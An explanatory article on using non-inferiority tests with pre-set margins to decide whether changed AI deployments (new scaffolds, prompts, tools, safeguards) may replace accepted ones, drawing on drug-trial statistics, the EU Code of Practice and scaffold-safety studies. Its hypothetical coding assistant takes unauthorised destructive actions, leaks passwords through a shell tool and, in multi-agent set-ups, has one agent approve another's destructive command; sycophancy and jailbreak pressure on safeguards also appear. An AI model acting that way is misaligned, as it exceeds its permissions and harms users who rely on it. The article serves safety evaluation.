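# Non-inferiority margins for safety sign-off on changed AI deployments

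## What a non-inferiority test shows about safety

A non-inferiority test statistically compares a new version of something with an established one. The new version passes only if the data rule out that it is worse by a stated amount or more. The testers must state this amount, called the margin, before they see any results. A pass means that any loss is very probably smaller than the margin they decided to tolerate. It does not show that the two versions perform alike or that the new one is better.

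Non-inferiority testing developed in drug trials. Researchers can test a new drug against a placebo when no good treatment exists. When a treatment already saves lives or prevents lasting injury, withholding it would be unethical, so they compare the new drug with the established one and try to show that it is not much worse. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. Earlier placebo trials had shown that an older clot-dissolving drug, streptokinase, cut mortality by 2.6 percentage points (pp), or by 2.1 pp on a cautious estimate. The FDA wanted a new drug to keep at least half of the cautious estimate, so the reteplase trial had to rule out a rise in mortality of 1.05 pp over streptokinase. The trial did so, and the FDA approved reteplase.

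That guidance offers no recommendations on using such trials to evaluate a drug's safety. The European Medicines Agency's later draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) lists "non-inferior safety" among the aims a trial can have, which means providing evidence that a treatment does not increase the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. Public consultation on the draft ended in May 2026.

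AI developers face a similar decision whenever they rebuild a product around a model they have already released. Users usually interact with a deployment configuration, which is the model together with its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any user's request), tools, scaffold, safeguards and permissions. The scaffold is the software that splits up tasks, calls the model repeatedly, runs tools or links several agents. When any of these parts changes while the model stays the same, someone has to decide whether the new configuration (the candidate configuration) may replace the accepted one (the reference configuration). Non-inferiority testing suits that decision, though most of the statistics come from medicine and the direct evidence on AI agents is recent and limited.

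### The trouble with "no significant difference"

Suppose a team rewrites the prompt and scaffold around an unchanged model. It runs 200 test tasks on each configuration and counts four harmful actions under the old version and six under the new. A standard significance test assumes that the two rates are equal and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. Counts of four and six would not be surprising, so the team reports no significant difference in harm and calls the new version as safe as the old one.

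The conclusion does not follow from these counts. A 95% confidence interval for the change in the harm rate (a range built by a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100) runs from roughly −2.1 to +4.1 percentage points, so the new scaffold may have removed nearly all the harm or tripled it. If it had doubled the rate, from 2% to 4%, a test of this size would have produced a significant result only about one time in five, and the team would have reported the same reassuring conclusion the other four times.

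Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a non-significant result means only that the data are unsurprising if there is no effect, and that the study may have been too small to detect one. Researchers have long mistaken such results for evidence of no effect. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in a single psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

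Widely used safety benchmarks are small enough to miss real increases in harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often each of eight test suites would detect a halving of the harm rate from an assumed 1%. The chance ranged from 15% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59% for one of 2,100, and reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per version. The calculation gives the same result if the versions are swapped, so a developer using any of these suites would often miss a doubling of harm from 0.5% to 1%.

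Published safety reports also use this wording. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI writes that the model performs "on par" with its predecessor on tests of disallowed content and that for most categories "regressions are not statistically significant". OpenAI was comparing two models rather than two scaffolds, and the new model may well be as safe as the old one. But a non-significant result supports that conclusion only if the reader also knows how large a regression the tests could have missed.

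Even a better test for degradation cannot show that a changed model is safe just by finding no significant degradation. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes a one-sided test for models that developers have altered to run more cheaply. It uses only the test items on which the two versions disagree, and it signals a degradation if the original was right on significantly more than half of them. This is a sensible way to detect degradation. But Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, points out that failing to detect degradation certifies nothing, because certification needs a margin declared beforehand. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had declared a margin. Those claims concerned accuracy, not harm, but a safety claim needs a declared margin too.

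Failing to find a difference with an ordinary significance test does not establish that any difference is tolerable, even if the test had an 80% chance of detecting one that matters. Nettiksimmons, in *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?*, an introduction for people who test software, compares this approach to searching 80% of a room for a backpack and then declaring that the backpack is somewhere else. Analysts of generic drugs used the approach for years to show that a copy delivered as much of the drug to the bloodstream as the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that it can penalise precise measurement. Suppose differences of up to 20 units are tolerable. In his example, a study that measures a difference of 10 with a standard error of 6 (the typical size of the error in its estimate) leads to a verdict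 of equivalence. A more precise study that measures the same difference with a standard error of 2 does not, because the difference is now statistically significant. The rate of wrong approvals can also exceed the 5% that many users of the approach assumed. It could reach 9.6% in a study of moderate size, and the maximum rises towards 20% as studies grow.

### The hypotheses and the rule for passing

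The way out is to reverse the burden of proof. Write $p_{old}$ for the rate of harm under the reference configuration, $p_{new}$ for the rate under the candidate and $\Delta$ for the margin. The null hypothesis, which stands until the data overturn it, is now that the candidate is unacceptably worse:

$$H_0: p_{new} - p_{old} \ge \Delta$$

$$H_1: p_{new} - p_{old} < \Delta$$

The candidate passes when the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for $p_{new} - p_{old}$ lies below $\Delta$. For two separate sets of test runs, with $n_{old}$ and $n_{new}$ tasks and observed rates $\hat p_{old}$ and $\hat p_{new}$, the simplest version of the rule is

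$$(\hat p_{new} - \hat p_{old}) + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{new}(1-\hat p_{new})}{n_{new}} + \frac{\hat p_{old}(1-\hat p_{old})}{n_{old}}} < \Delta$$

Other formulas work better for small rates, and their limits need not sit evenly on either side of the estimate.

If the team with four and six harmful actions sets a margin of 0.5 pp, its candidate fails because the upper limit is 4.1 pp, far above the margin. Even if both counts were four, the upper limit would be about 2.7 pp and the candidate would still fail. The small sample that helped the team under the ordinary test now makes passing harder, and the honest way to pass is to run more tasks.

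Two mistakes remain possible. A false approval is a pass for a candidate whose true worsening is at least as large as the margin. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% outside at each end, and only the upper end matters, so the chance of a false approval is about 2.5% when the true worsening equals the margin and lower when the worsening is larger. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency both use this convention. The opposite mistake is to withhold a pass from a candidate that is no worse. Power is the probability that the test passes such a candidate, and it depends heavily on the number of test tasks. A candidate that doesn't pass may still be acceptable. Schuirmann made the same point about generic drugs: failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true, and a further study of the same products could still succeed.

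A team has to set the margin before it sees the data, because any dataset rules out differences above some size, and a team that picks $\Delta$ afterwards can always find one that it passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of version changes in AI models that grade other models' output, reports the smallest margin each of its null results would have met, and labels these figures exclusion bounds instead of findings of equivalence. One comparison, with 33 observations, could exclude only differences larger than 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper treats it as inconclusive. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the fact, because nobody can then show convincingly that the data did not drive the choice.

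### One side or two

The hypotheses above guard against a change in one direction, while an equivalence test guards against a change in either. Schuirmann's two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) does this with one test to rule out that the new version is lower by $\Delta$ or more and another to rule out that it is higher by $\Delta$ or more. Both tests must succeed to show equivalence. In practice, the analyst checks whether the whole confidence interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$, using a 90% interval if each test allows a 5% error and a 95% interval if each allows 2.5%.

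Generic drugs must be tested for equivalence in both directions, since too much of a drug in the blood can be as dangerous as too little. For a harm rate, only an increase is a concern. A candidate that cut harmful actions from 2% to 1% would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 percentage points, but that would be no reason to refuse sign-off. The FDA reasons the same way about effectiveness. Because the aim is to show that the new drug is not materially worse, "the interest is one-sided".

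*AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a procedure for deciding whether an AI model can replace a human annotator, in a one-sided and a two-sided form. Models that were better than the humans passed the one-sided form 98.4% of the time. They passed the two-sided form only 3.0% of the time when it used the margin setting calibrated for the one-sided form.

Two-sided tests are still useful in safety work. If the grader that counts harms is what changes, an error in either direction makes the count wrong. An unexpectedly large drop in the harm rate is also worth investigating, because the agent may have stopped attempting the tasks or the grader may have stopped detecting the harm.

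### Four results against one margin

Consider an invented example, with figures that describe no real product. A coding assistant meets 100,000 hazard-prone tasks a month, meaning tasks in which it has a real opportunity to do damage, such as deleting files or altering a live database. In 2% of them it takes an unauthorised harmful action, which makes 2,000 such actions a month. Its developer wants to add a multi-agent scaffold, in which several instances of the model divide up the work, and to rewrite the system prompt. The model and the tools stay as they are. The developer has set a margin of 0.5 pp, working from the number of additional harmful actions it is prepared to risk; at this volume 0.5 pp comes to 500 a month. The test could come out in any of these ways:

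| Measured change in harm rate | 95% interval | Result against a margin of 0.5 pp |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 pp | −0.2 to +0.4 pp | Passes |
| +0.3 pp | −0.2 to +0.8 pp | Inconclusive |
| +0.3 pp | +0.1 to +0.45 pp | Measurably worse, yet passes |
| +1.0 pp | +0.6 to +1.4 pp | Fails |

With a change of +0.1 pp, the upper limit is 0.4, so the candidate passes. It may still take up to 400 more harmful actions a month than the reference, which the developer has agreed to accept.

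Under an ordinary significance test, the inconclusive result would count as "no significant difference" because its interval includes zero. The interval also includes a rise of 0.8 pp, or 800 more harmful actions a month, so the candidate does not pass. It has not been shown to be unacceptable either, and a larger test might settle the matter. The +1.0 pp result needs no larger test, because even the lower limit of its interval, 600 more harmful actions a month, exceeds the margin.

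People new to the method tend to object to the remaining case, in which the candidate passes despite doing more harm than the reference. The estimate is the same +0.3 pp as in the inconclusive result, but the interval is narrower and lies entirely between zero and the margin. The extra harm is between 100 and 450 actions a month. The FDA's illustrations include this case, with a drug that is inferior to its comparator but meets the non-inferiority standard. An older European guideline, quoted by Nettiksimmons, states that such a result is adequate if the margin was right, and that if anyone finds it unacceptable, the margin was wrong.

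In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of AI scaffold, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. The study preregistered an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points (pp). Two of the scaffolds, a multi-agent one and ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, each lowered measured safety by 0.8 pp. Both drops were statistically significant, and both were equivalent to no change within the 2 pp margin. Neither scaffold could have passed with a 0.5 pp margin, because the estimated drop alone exceeds it. The third scaffold, map-reduce, which splits a task among separate workers and merges their answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 pp, with an interval from 6.4 to 8.1, far outside the 2 pp margin.

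The benchmarks behind these figures cover bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which are quite different from harms such as an agent wiping a database. The averages also hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 pp and Llama 4 better by 18.8 pp. A developer could therefore learn little about the model it deploys from a pass for the average of six models.

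### What a pass leaves open

The value of a pass depends on the test's ability to detect a real difference, which trial statisticians call assay sensitivity. If streptokinase had not worked on the patients in the reteplase trial, matching it would not have shown that reteplase worked. A test of a coding assistant can fail in the same way if its tasks give the agent no opportunity to do damage, or if the grader overlooks the damage it does. Both configurations then score close to zero and the candidate passes. Bad tasks can therefore help a candidate pass, although running too few tasks does not. The FDA warns that sloppy work tends to make a trial fail if it was designed to show a difference, but can produce a false pass in a non-inferiority trial.

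A changed deployment can also harm different people than before, even if its overall rate of harmful actions is acceptable. Singh looked at 145 comparisons in which a compressed model and its baseline had exactly the same accuracy, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. If the same is true of harmful actions, a new scaffold could leave the rate at 2% while shifting the harm to tasks and users that were previously unaffected.

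A non-inferiority test compares the candidate's risk with the reference's, so a pass does not show that either is safe. With its original scaffold, the invented assistant takes 2,000 unauthorised harmful actions a month, and the test is designed to pass a candidate that does the same amount of damage. If 2,000 is too many, passing the test does not make it acceptable. A developer whose first release was careless has therefore set itself an easy standard for the next one.

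A non-inferiority test does not show whether the harm rate is tolerable in itself. Kaur distinguishes comparing two models from putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate, and the upper limit is often easier to establish. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence, provided the prompts are independent and resemble real use. Running the same 520 prompts on each of two models would give only a 23% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. A developer could reasonably demand limits on both how much worse the candidate may be and how harmful it may be overall. The European Medicines Agency makes a similar distinction for medicines. A trial that rules out the margin does not automatically lead to a favourable judgement on benefits and risks, which regulators base on all the evidence.

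## Which changes need a test, and what to compare them with

Companies that run AI products often change their prompts, tools and safeguards, and a full non-inferiority test of every change would take more effort than most changes justify. They need a rule for deciding which changes to test. They also need to choose the reference configuration carefully, because a candidate that matches a harmful reference is also harmful. The EU and the largest AI developers have written rules on when to reassess a model, and one of the EU's rules resembles a non-inferiority test. But these rules cover catastrophic or very large-scale risks, so developers have to work out most of their own policy for everyday harms.

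### Sorting changes by what they alter

We can sort changes by the part of the deployment they alter. A reworded system prompt can change how the model tends to behave, but it gives the model no new powers. A new scaffold changes how many times the software calls the model, what input the model gets on each call and whether anything checks the result. Tools make actions possible, and permissions determine whether a person must approve them first. Safeguards, such as filters on the model's output, affect how much harmful behaviour reaches the world. Using more computation for each answer (inference compute) can make an unchanged model more capable. A product can also gain a new kind of user while its software stays the same.

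A team cannot predict how large a change's effect will be from its type. In Gringras's experiment, map-reduce lowered measured safety about nine times as much as ReAct did. A team that tested ReAct and then exempted other scaffold changes from testing would have missed the larger drop.

Several changes can share one test if they will be released together and could cause the same harms, in the same tasks, for the same users. For the hypothetical coding assistant, a new scaffold, a reworded prompt and a bigger compute budget could normally be tested together. A change to the safeguards usually needs its own test, because ordinary tasks rarely test a filter hard. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also requires developers to assess their safeguards under adversarial pressure, for example from jailbreaks (prompts written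 to get around them).

Offering the assistant to a new kind of user requires new test tasks. If it was built for professional programmers and is now offered to beginners, the old tasks no longer represent how people use it. More traffic can also increase the total harm without changing the harm rate. If traffic doubles to 200,000 hazard-prone tasks a month and the harm rate stays at 2%, harmful actions double to 4,000. A test that compares rates will not detect that increase.

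### How a bundle hides its parts

Testing several changes together shows whether the whole bundle may replace the reference, which is enough for sign-off, but not what each change does. Suppose the assistant's new multi-agent scaffold raises the harm rate from 2% to 3%, while a stricter prompt lowers it by 0.9 pp. The combined rate is 2.1%, so with enough test tasks the bundle will probably pass against a margin of 0.5 pp. Later, someone shortens the prompt to save money and skips the test because only the wording has changed. If the edit removes the strict instructions, the rate rises to 3%, which is 1,000 more harmful actions a month than under the original configuration.

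A team can separate the two effects by testing all four combinations. Write $p_{00}$ for the harm rate with neither change, $p_{10}$ with only the scaffold, $p_{01}$ with only the prompt and $p_{11}$ with both. Then

$$p_{11}-p_{00} = (p_{10}-p_{00}) + (p_{01}-p_{00}) + I$$

where $I$ is the interaction, the extra harm or benefit that appears only when the changes occur together. In the example $I$ is zero, but it need not be. A strict prompt may stop working if the scaffold passes each sub-agent only a fragment of it, and a test of the prompt alone would then make the bundle look safer than it is.

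Sign-off still depends on the left-hand side of the equation. The four-way test costs more and is mainly worth the money when the team expects to alter the parts separately later. A cheaper precaution is to record which changes passed together and require a new test before anyone removes one of them. The European Commission's Code supports the general idea. Its examples of how to show that an evaluation is sound include controlling for confounding variables and varying individual parts of the set-up, such as the strength of prompts and safeguards.

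### Written triggers for reassessment

The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. It was released on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect that August, and enforcement was due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which its chairs assumed would be about 5 to 15 companies when they drafted it. The chapter usually won't cover a business that builds an agent on someone else's model.

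A provider that signs the Code submits a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. Examples include further training, "access to additional tools", an "increase in inference compute" and material changes in the model's use or its integration into AI systems. Other examples are serious incidents, near misses and evidence that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. If the provider makes the change itself, it must complete the update and a full risk assessment before the change reaches the market, but it need not repeat earlier work that still applies.

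The table matches each type of change to the nearest provision in the Code. The comparisons in the last column are suggestions and do not come from the Code.

| Change | Nearest provision in the Code | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Not named; covered if it materially alters the model's tendencies | Same tasks under both prompts |
| Scaffold | Changed integration into AI systems | Same tasks under both scaffolds |
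| Tools and permissions | Access to additional tools | Same tasks for old harms, an absolute limit for new ones |
| Safeguards | Materially weaker safeguards, a ground for reviewing the provider's whole safety framework | Same attacks on both versions |
| Inference compute | Increase in inference compute | Same tasks at both budgets |
| User population | Changed use | New users' tasks, plus a forecast of total harm |

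Google bases its decision to retest a model mainly on the model's capabilities. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external release. A later version needs another assessment if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the increase could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. Google looks for such increases after it completes a round of post-training (the further training that follows a model's main training run), so a new scaffold around an unchanged model would not by itself prompt a check. Google tries to account for new scaffolds in advance by evaluating models with the scaffolding and inference compute it expects people to use, but this protects users only if it predicts future scaffolds well.

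Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also focuses on models. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and between reports it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. An old model with new tools does not clearly qualify. The policy covers changes to safeguards separately. If Anthropic departs from the protections described in a Risk Report, it commits to tracking and reporting noteworthy changes, and it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. This aim is close to that of a non-inferiority test, but the policy gives no margin.

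The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy did set numerical triggers, requiring a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training scale that accounts for efficiency gains) or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months because teams were prioritizing frequent evaluations over thorough ones. A fixed trigger leaves little room for dispute about when to test, but it can use up time needed for better tests.

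*Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two documents that OpenAI uses to decide whether to deploy a model. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers the design of its protections and the evidence that they work. An internal advisory group reviews both and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. A new tool or scaffold can put either report out of date even when the model is the same.

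Words such as "materially", "meaningful" and "significantly" leave the decision to the company that wants to release the change. These policies also focus on extreme harms. The Code specifies four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. A coding assistant that wipes a customer's database would probably not trigger a reassessment under any of them.

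The Code requires providers to state in the Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. A deployer could similarly list the changes that need a full test, before it has a particular change to defend. The list might include any tool that can alter data, any removal of a human approval step, any weakening of a safeguard and any scaffold that adds agents. Other changes could get a quick check, much as the Code's signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define in advance. If the quick check went badly, the change would get a full test. Changes on the list should get the full test even if a quick check finds no problem, because a small check can easily miss a real increase in harm.

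### The Code's rule for "similarly safe" models

Appendix 2 of the Code is the closest existing rule to a non-inferiority test. It lets a provider compare a model with a "safe reference model", one systemic risk at a time. A model may serve as the reference if it meets all of these conditions:

- It came onto the market before the Code's publication. Alternatively, it has completed the full risk assessment and mitigation process, the provider has determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
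- The provider has sufficient visibility into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, tendencies, affordances (what its set-up allows it to do) and safety mitigations. The Code assumes this visibility for the provider's own models. It also assumes it for other models if the provider has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
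- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

Another model may then count as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets these conditions:

- After identifying the risks, the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model's scores are all lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error", on relevant light-weight benchmarks that are at least state of the art. The benchmarks must measure both general capabilities and those specific to the risk, and the provider must run them under the Code's rules for model evaluations. It may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
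- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safety mitigations that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The provider must allow "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error, when it judges whether it has enough visibility into the reference and whether the new model meets the last two conditions.

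The rule can apply to changed deployments as well as new models. In the Code's glossary, versions with different tools or safeguards are versions of the same model, and in comparisons "model" refers to a single version. On that reading, a provider could compare a model that has a new tool with the same model without it.

If a model qualifies as similarly safe for a risk, its provider no longer has to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk, or give outside evaluators free access to the model after release to study that risk. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code otherwise requires for its most capable models. The provider does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model, and if all its models qualify, it does not have to publish a summary of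 its safety framework either. It still has to explain in the Model Report how the model meets the criteria.

Neither set of criteria contains a numerical margin. The terms "negligible", "minor", "material" and "sufficiently wide" do not specify an amount. Suppose two versions each score 70% on a benchmark of 500 questions. Treating the results as separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference is about −5.7 to +5.7 percentage points, so equal scores are compatible with a clear rise in capability. The criteria do not specify whether the provider can accept the scores as equal or needs a much larger benchmark to meet the required safety margin.

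The Code's rule also differs from the non-inferiority test described earlier in that its benchmarks measure capabilities, not harm. A scaffold that makes the coding assistant much better at programming could fail the Code's benchmark condition even if it halved the number of harmful actions. A more reckless assistant with unchanged skills would pass that condition, and the last condition would stop the change only if the provider knew or had reason to suspect that something was wrong. This partly restores the problem with "no significant difference", because a provider that has not looked hard for differences will not know of any. A cautious developer would still want both kinds of evidence, because a harm rate measured on ordinary tasks may miss a new ability that only a malicious user would exploit, and a capability benchmark can detect it.

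### Harms the old configuration could not cause

The Code's condition about materially different scenarios points to a limit on any comparison. Suppose the coding assistant can edit files and databases within a project, and its developer now wants to add a shell tool, which would let it run almost any command on the computer. The assistant could then send a company's passwords to an outside server. If the old configuration had no way to do that, its rate for this harm is zero by construction. With $p_{old} = 0$, the null hypothesis becomes

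$$H_0: p_{new} \ge \Delta$$

and the test is now simply a limit on the candidate's own rate. Running the old configuration would add no information about this harm.

The old margin is a poor limit for password leaks. The developer chose 0.5 pp with deleted files and damaged databases in mind, and at 100,000 tasks a month it would permit up to 500 leaks. Counting the leaks together with the old harms would be worse. If the shell tool cut the old harms from 2,000 to 1,700 a month but added 300 leaks, the total would not change and the candidate could pass.

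Before testing, the developer should therefore list everything the candidate can do that the reference could not. Each new harm these abilities make possible needs its own absolute limit, and the non-inferiority test can cover the harms that both configurations can cause. Showing that the candidate meets an absolute limit may take a lot of testing. Even if the assistant leaked nothing in 3,000 suitable tasks, the developer could be 95% confident only that the leak rate was below 0.1%, or 100 leaks a month. For a harm this serious, cutting off the assistant's network access may be better than trying to prove that the rate is low enough.

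Adding other AI models can also create such harms. The Code includes other AI models among the tools a model can have, and lists collusion and poor coordination between AI systems as possible sources of risk. In a multi-agent scaffold, one agent might approve another's destructive command, which cannot happen with only one agent.

Some harms that look new could also happen in the old deployment. An assistant without a shell can still suggest a dangerous command that the user then runs. If the developer counts leaked passwords regardless of who ran the command, the old deployment's rate is above zero and a comparison makes sense. The test would have to include people, or a realistic simulation of them, because some users would notice the danger and not run the command.

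### A reference that nobody assessed

A changed deployment should usually be compared with the configuration that users have now, with its safeguards switched on. This assumes that there was good reason to accept the current configuration in the first place. Placebo trials provided that reason for the drug streptokinase, but many AI products have no comparable evidence.

The Code makes an exception of this kind for older models. A model put on the market before 10 July 2025 can be a safe reference model without having gone through the full assessment, provided it meets the other two conditions. A company that never investigated such a model may well have no grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The exception matters less as models improve, because a new model that clearly outscores one from early 2025 will generally fail the benchmark condition. If a reference model loses its status,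 the provider has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped for the model that relied on that reference.

If the reference was never assessed, the deployer can often assess it during the non-inferiority test, which runs both configurations anyway. The deployer should decide before the test what absolute rate of harmful actions it would accept. Suppose that limit is 1%, and the reference takes 100 harmful actions in 5,000 tasks. Its rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.6% to 2.4%, so it fails, and a candidate that only matches it should fail too. The deployer can then compare the candidate with an earlier configuration that passed a proper assessment, or drop the comparison and hold the candidate to the absolute limit.

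### A hosted model that changes underneath the deployer

Many businesses reach a model over the internet and do not control it. The provider may retrain the model or alter its safeguards while the deployer's own prompt, tools and scaffold stay unchanged. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that Google's framework treats versions as one model if their base capabilities come from the same foundational training run. Testing one of those versions does not test the others, even if they are all described as "the same" model.

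Such changes make stored test results unreliable as a reference. Suppose the coding assistant runs on a hosted model and had a harm rate of 2% in March. The provider then improves the model, which would lower the rate to 1.4% with the old scaffold. In June the developer tests a new scaffold, measures 2% and concludes that nothing has changed. But the new scaffold has added 0.6 percentage points, more than the margin allows. Users are no worse off than in March, but keeping the old scaffold would now spare them 600 harmful actions a month.

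The remedy is to alternate runs of the reference and the candidate over the same period, so that any change by the provider affects both. If the provider offers fixed, dated versions of its model, the deployer can keep using one until it has tested the next. The deployer can also repeat a standard set of tasks at regular intervals to detect unannounced changes.

If the provider withdraws the old version, the deployer can no longer run its reference and has only stored results to compare against. The comparison is fair only if the tasks and grading have stayed the same. The deployer also needs an absolute limit for the updated model. If the update exceeds that limit, the deployer can add its own safeguards or move to another provider, and either creates a new candidate configuration that needs testing.

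## Choosing the harms to measure

A non-inferiority test compares two versions only on the outcomes its designers choose to count. So far, all 2,000 of the hypothetical coding assistant's monthly harmful actions have counted equally. Suppose 1,900 of them overwrite a file the user can restore from a backup, and 100 delete a live database. A new scaffold reduces the overwritten files to 1,500 but increases the deleted databases to 300. The total falls to 1,800, so with enough test tasks the candidate passes easily, although few customers would consider it safer.

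A serious harm needs its own margin as well as its own measure. Even when database deletions are counted separately, their rise from 0.1% to 0.3% of hazard-prone tasks is only 0.2 pp, within the 0.5 pp margin the developer chose for all harms together. Under that margin, deletions could grow from 100 a month to almost 600.

Two outcomes can share a measure if the developer would accept one more of the first in exchange for one fewer of the second. Losing one kind of recoverable file and losing another might meet that condition, but losing a file and losing a live database would not. The candidate has to pass on every measure. This requirement does not increase the risk of a false approval on any of them, but each extra measure gives an acceptable candidate another chance to fail, so the list should be short.

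### How an average conceals a loss

Gringras's experiment shows how much an average can conceal. A developer who applied a 2 pp margin to the averages would approve the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds (−0.8 pp each) and reject map-reduce (−7.3 pp).

Of the four benchmarks, BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The sycophancy questions describe a user with strong opinions and test whether the model simply agrees. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. The table gives the change in the share of safe answers on each benchmark, in percentage points, with a 90% interval. A minus sign means a loss of safety.

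| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 (−0.72 to +0.31), equivalent | −7.55 (−8.58 to −6.48) | −8.31 (−9.16 to −7.52) |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 (−1.13 to +1.70), equivalent | +2.06 (+0.85 to +3.31) | +0.24 (−1.54 to +2.07) |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 (−0.06 to +1.29), equivalent | +4.13 (+3.20 to +5.12) | −19.35 (−20.54 to −18.14) |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.24 (−6.39 to −4.13) | −0.48 (−1.24 to +0.28), equivalent | +6.68 (+5.04 to +8.35) |

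Only 4 of the 12 comparisons are equivalent within ±2 percentage points (pp). The multi-agent scaffold lost 7.55 pp on the bias test but looks harmless on average because gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy cancelled most of that loss. ReAct's small average drop came almost entirely from the refusal benchmark.

Some comparisons missed equivalence only because safety improved. In a one-sided test with the same 2-percentage-point margin and a 5% error rate, 8 of the 12 would pass. The other four would fail, with the whole interval beyond the margin. Each of the three scaffolds has at least one of these failures, so a developer that required a pass on every benchmark would have approved none of them.

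The average also depends on how many questions each benchmark contains. TruthfulQA has 817 and the sycophancy set has 500. If TruthfulQA had 2,000 questions with the same pattern of answers, the multi-agent scaffold's average change would have been about +0.8 pp instead of −0.8 pp.

Gringras also estimated how well a single composite score would preserve the differences between models if other scaffolds and benchmarks replaced the ones in the study. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), the estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. That interval is too wide to support basing a release decision on one composite score.

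### What a benchmark score contains

Even a single benchmark can mix different harms. Half of the BBQ questions are ambiguous, and the right answer is that there is not enough information. In the other half, the passage contains the answer. With the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, while accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The overall bias score became much worse, although the models did not become more likely to give stereotyped answers when the passage lacked the necessary information.

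The scaffold's critic may be responsible. The critic is a second call to the same model, told to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false answers, and the first agent may then revise its answer once. In a follow-up on 300 BBQ questions, Gringras varied the forcefulness of the scaffold's instructions to check for bias. The most forceful version raised the share of "unknown" answers to answerable questions from 9.4% to 31.6%. A mild version with the same number of calls changed overall accuracy by less than 4 percentage points in every model, so the wording mattered more than the extra steps.

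An assistant that will not give an answer contained in its prompt has a defect, but a different one from discrimination. A developer worried about discrimination could use the ambiguous questions to measure bias and the answerable ones to measure excessive caution, and set a margin for each.

Averaging over models can also hide a large loss in one of them. Under map-reduce, the average sycophancy score barely moved because Opus 4.6's loss of 16.8 pp and Llama 4's gain of 18.8 pp nearly cancelled out. The multi-agent scaffold's loss on BBQ also varied by model, reaching 11.9 pp for GPT-5.2.

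### When a scaffold changes the question

Part of map-reduce's large loss may come from the format of the benchmarks, three of which (out of four) use multiple-choice questions. The scaffold has the model divide a question into sub-questions, sends each one to a separate worker, and combines the workers' answers in a final call. That call includes the original question with its answer options, but each worker receives only its own sub-question.

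Gringras traced 150 runs to find where the answer options were dropped. Markers of the options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the dividing step, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The workers were in effect answering open questions, and the final call had to match their answers to the listed options.

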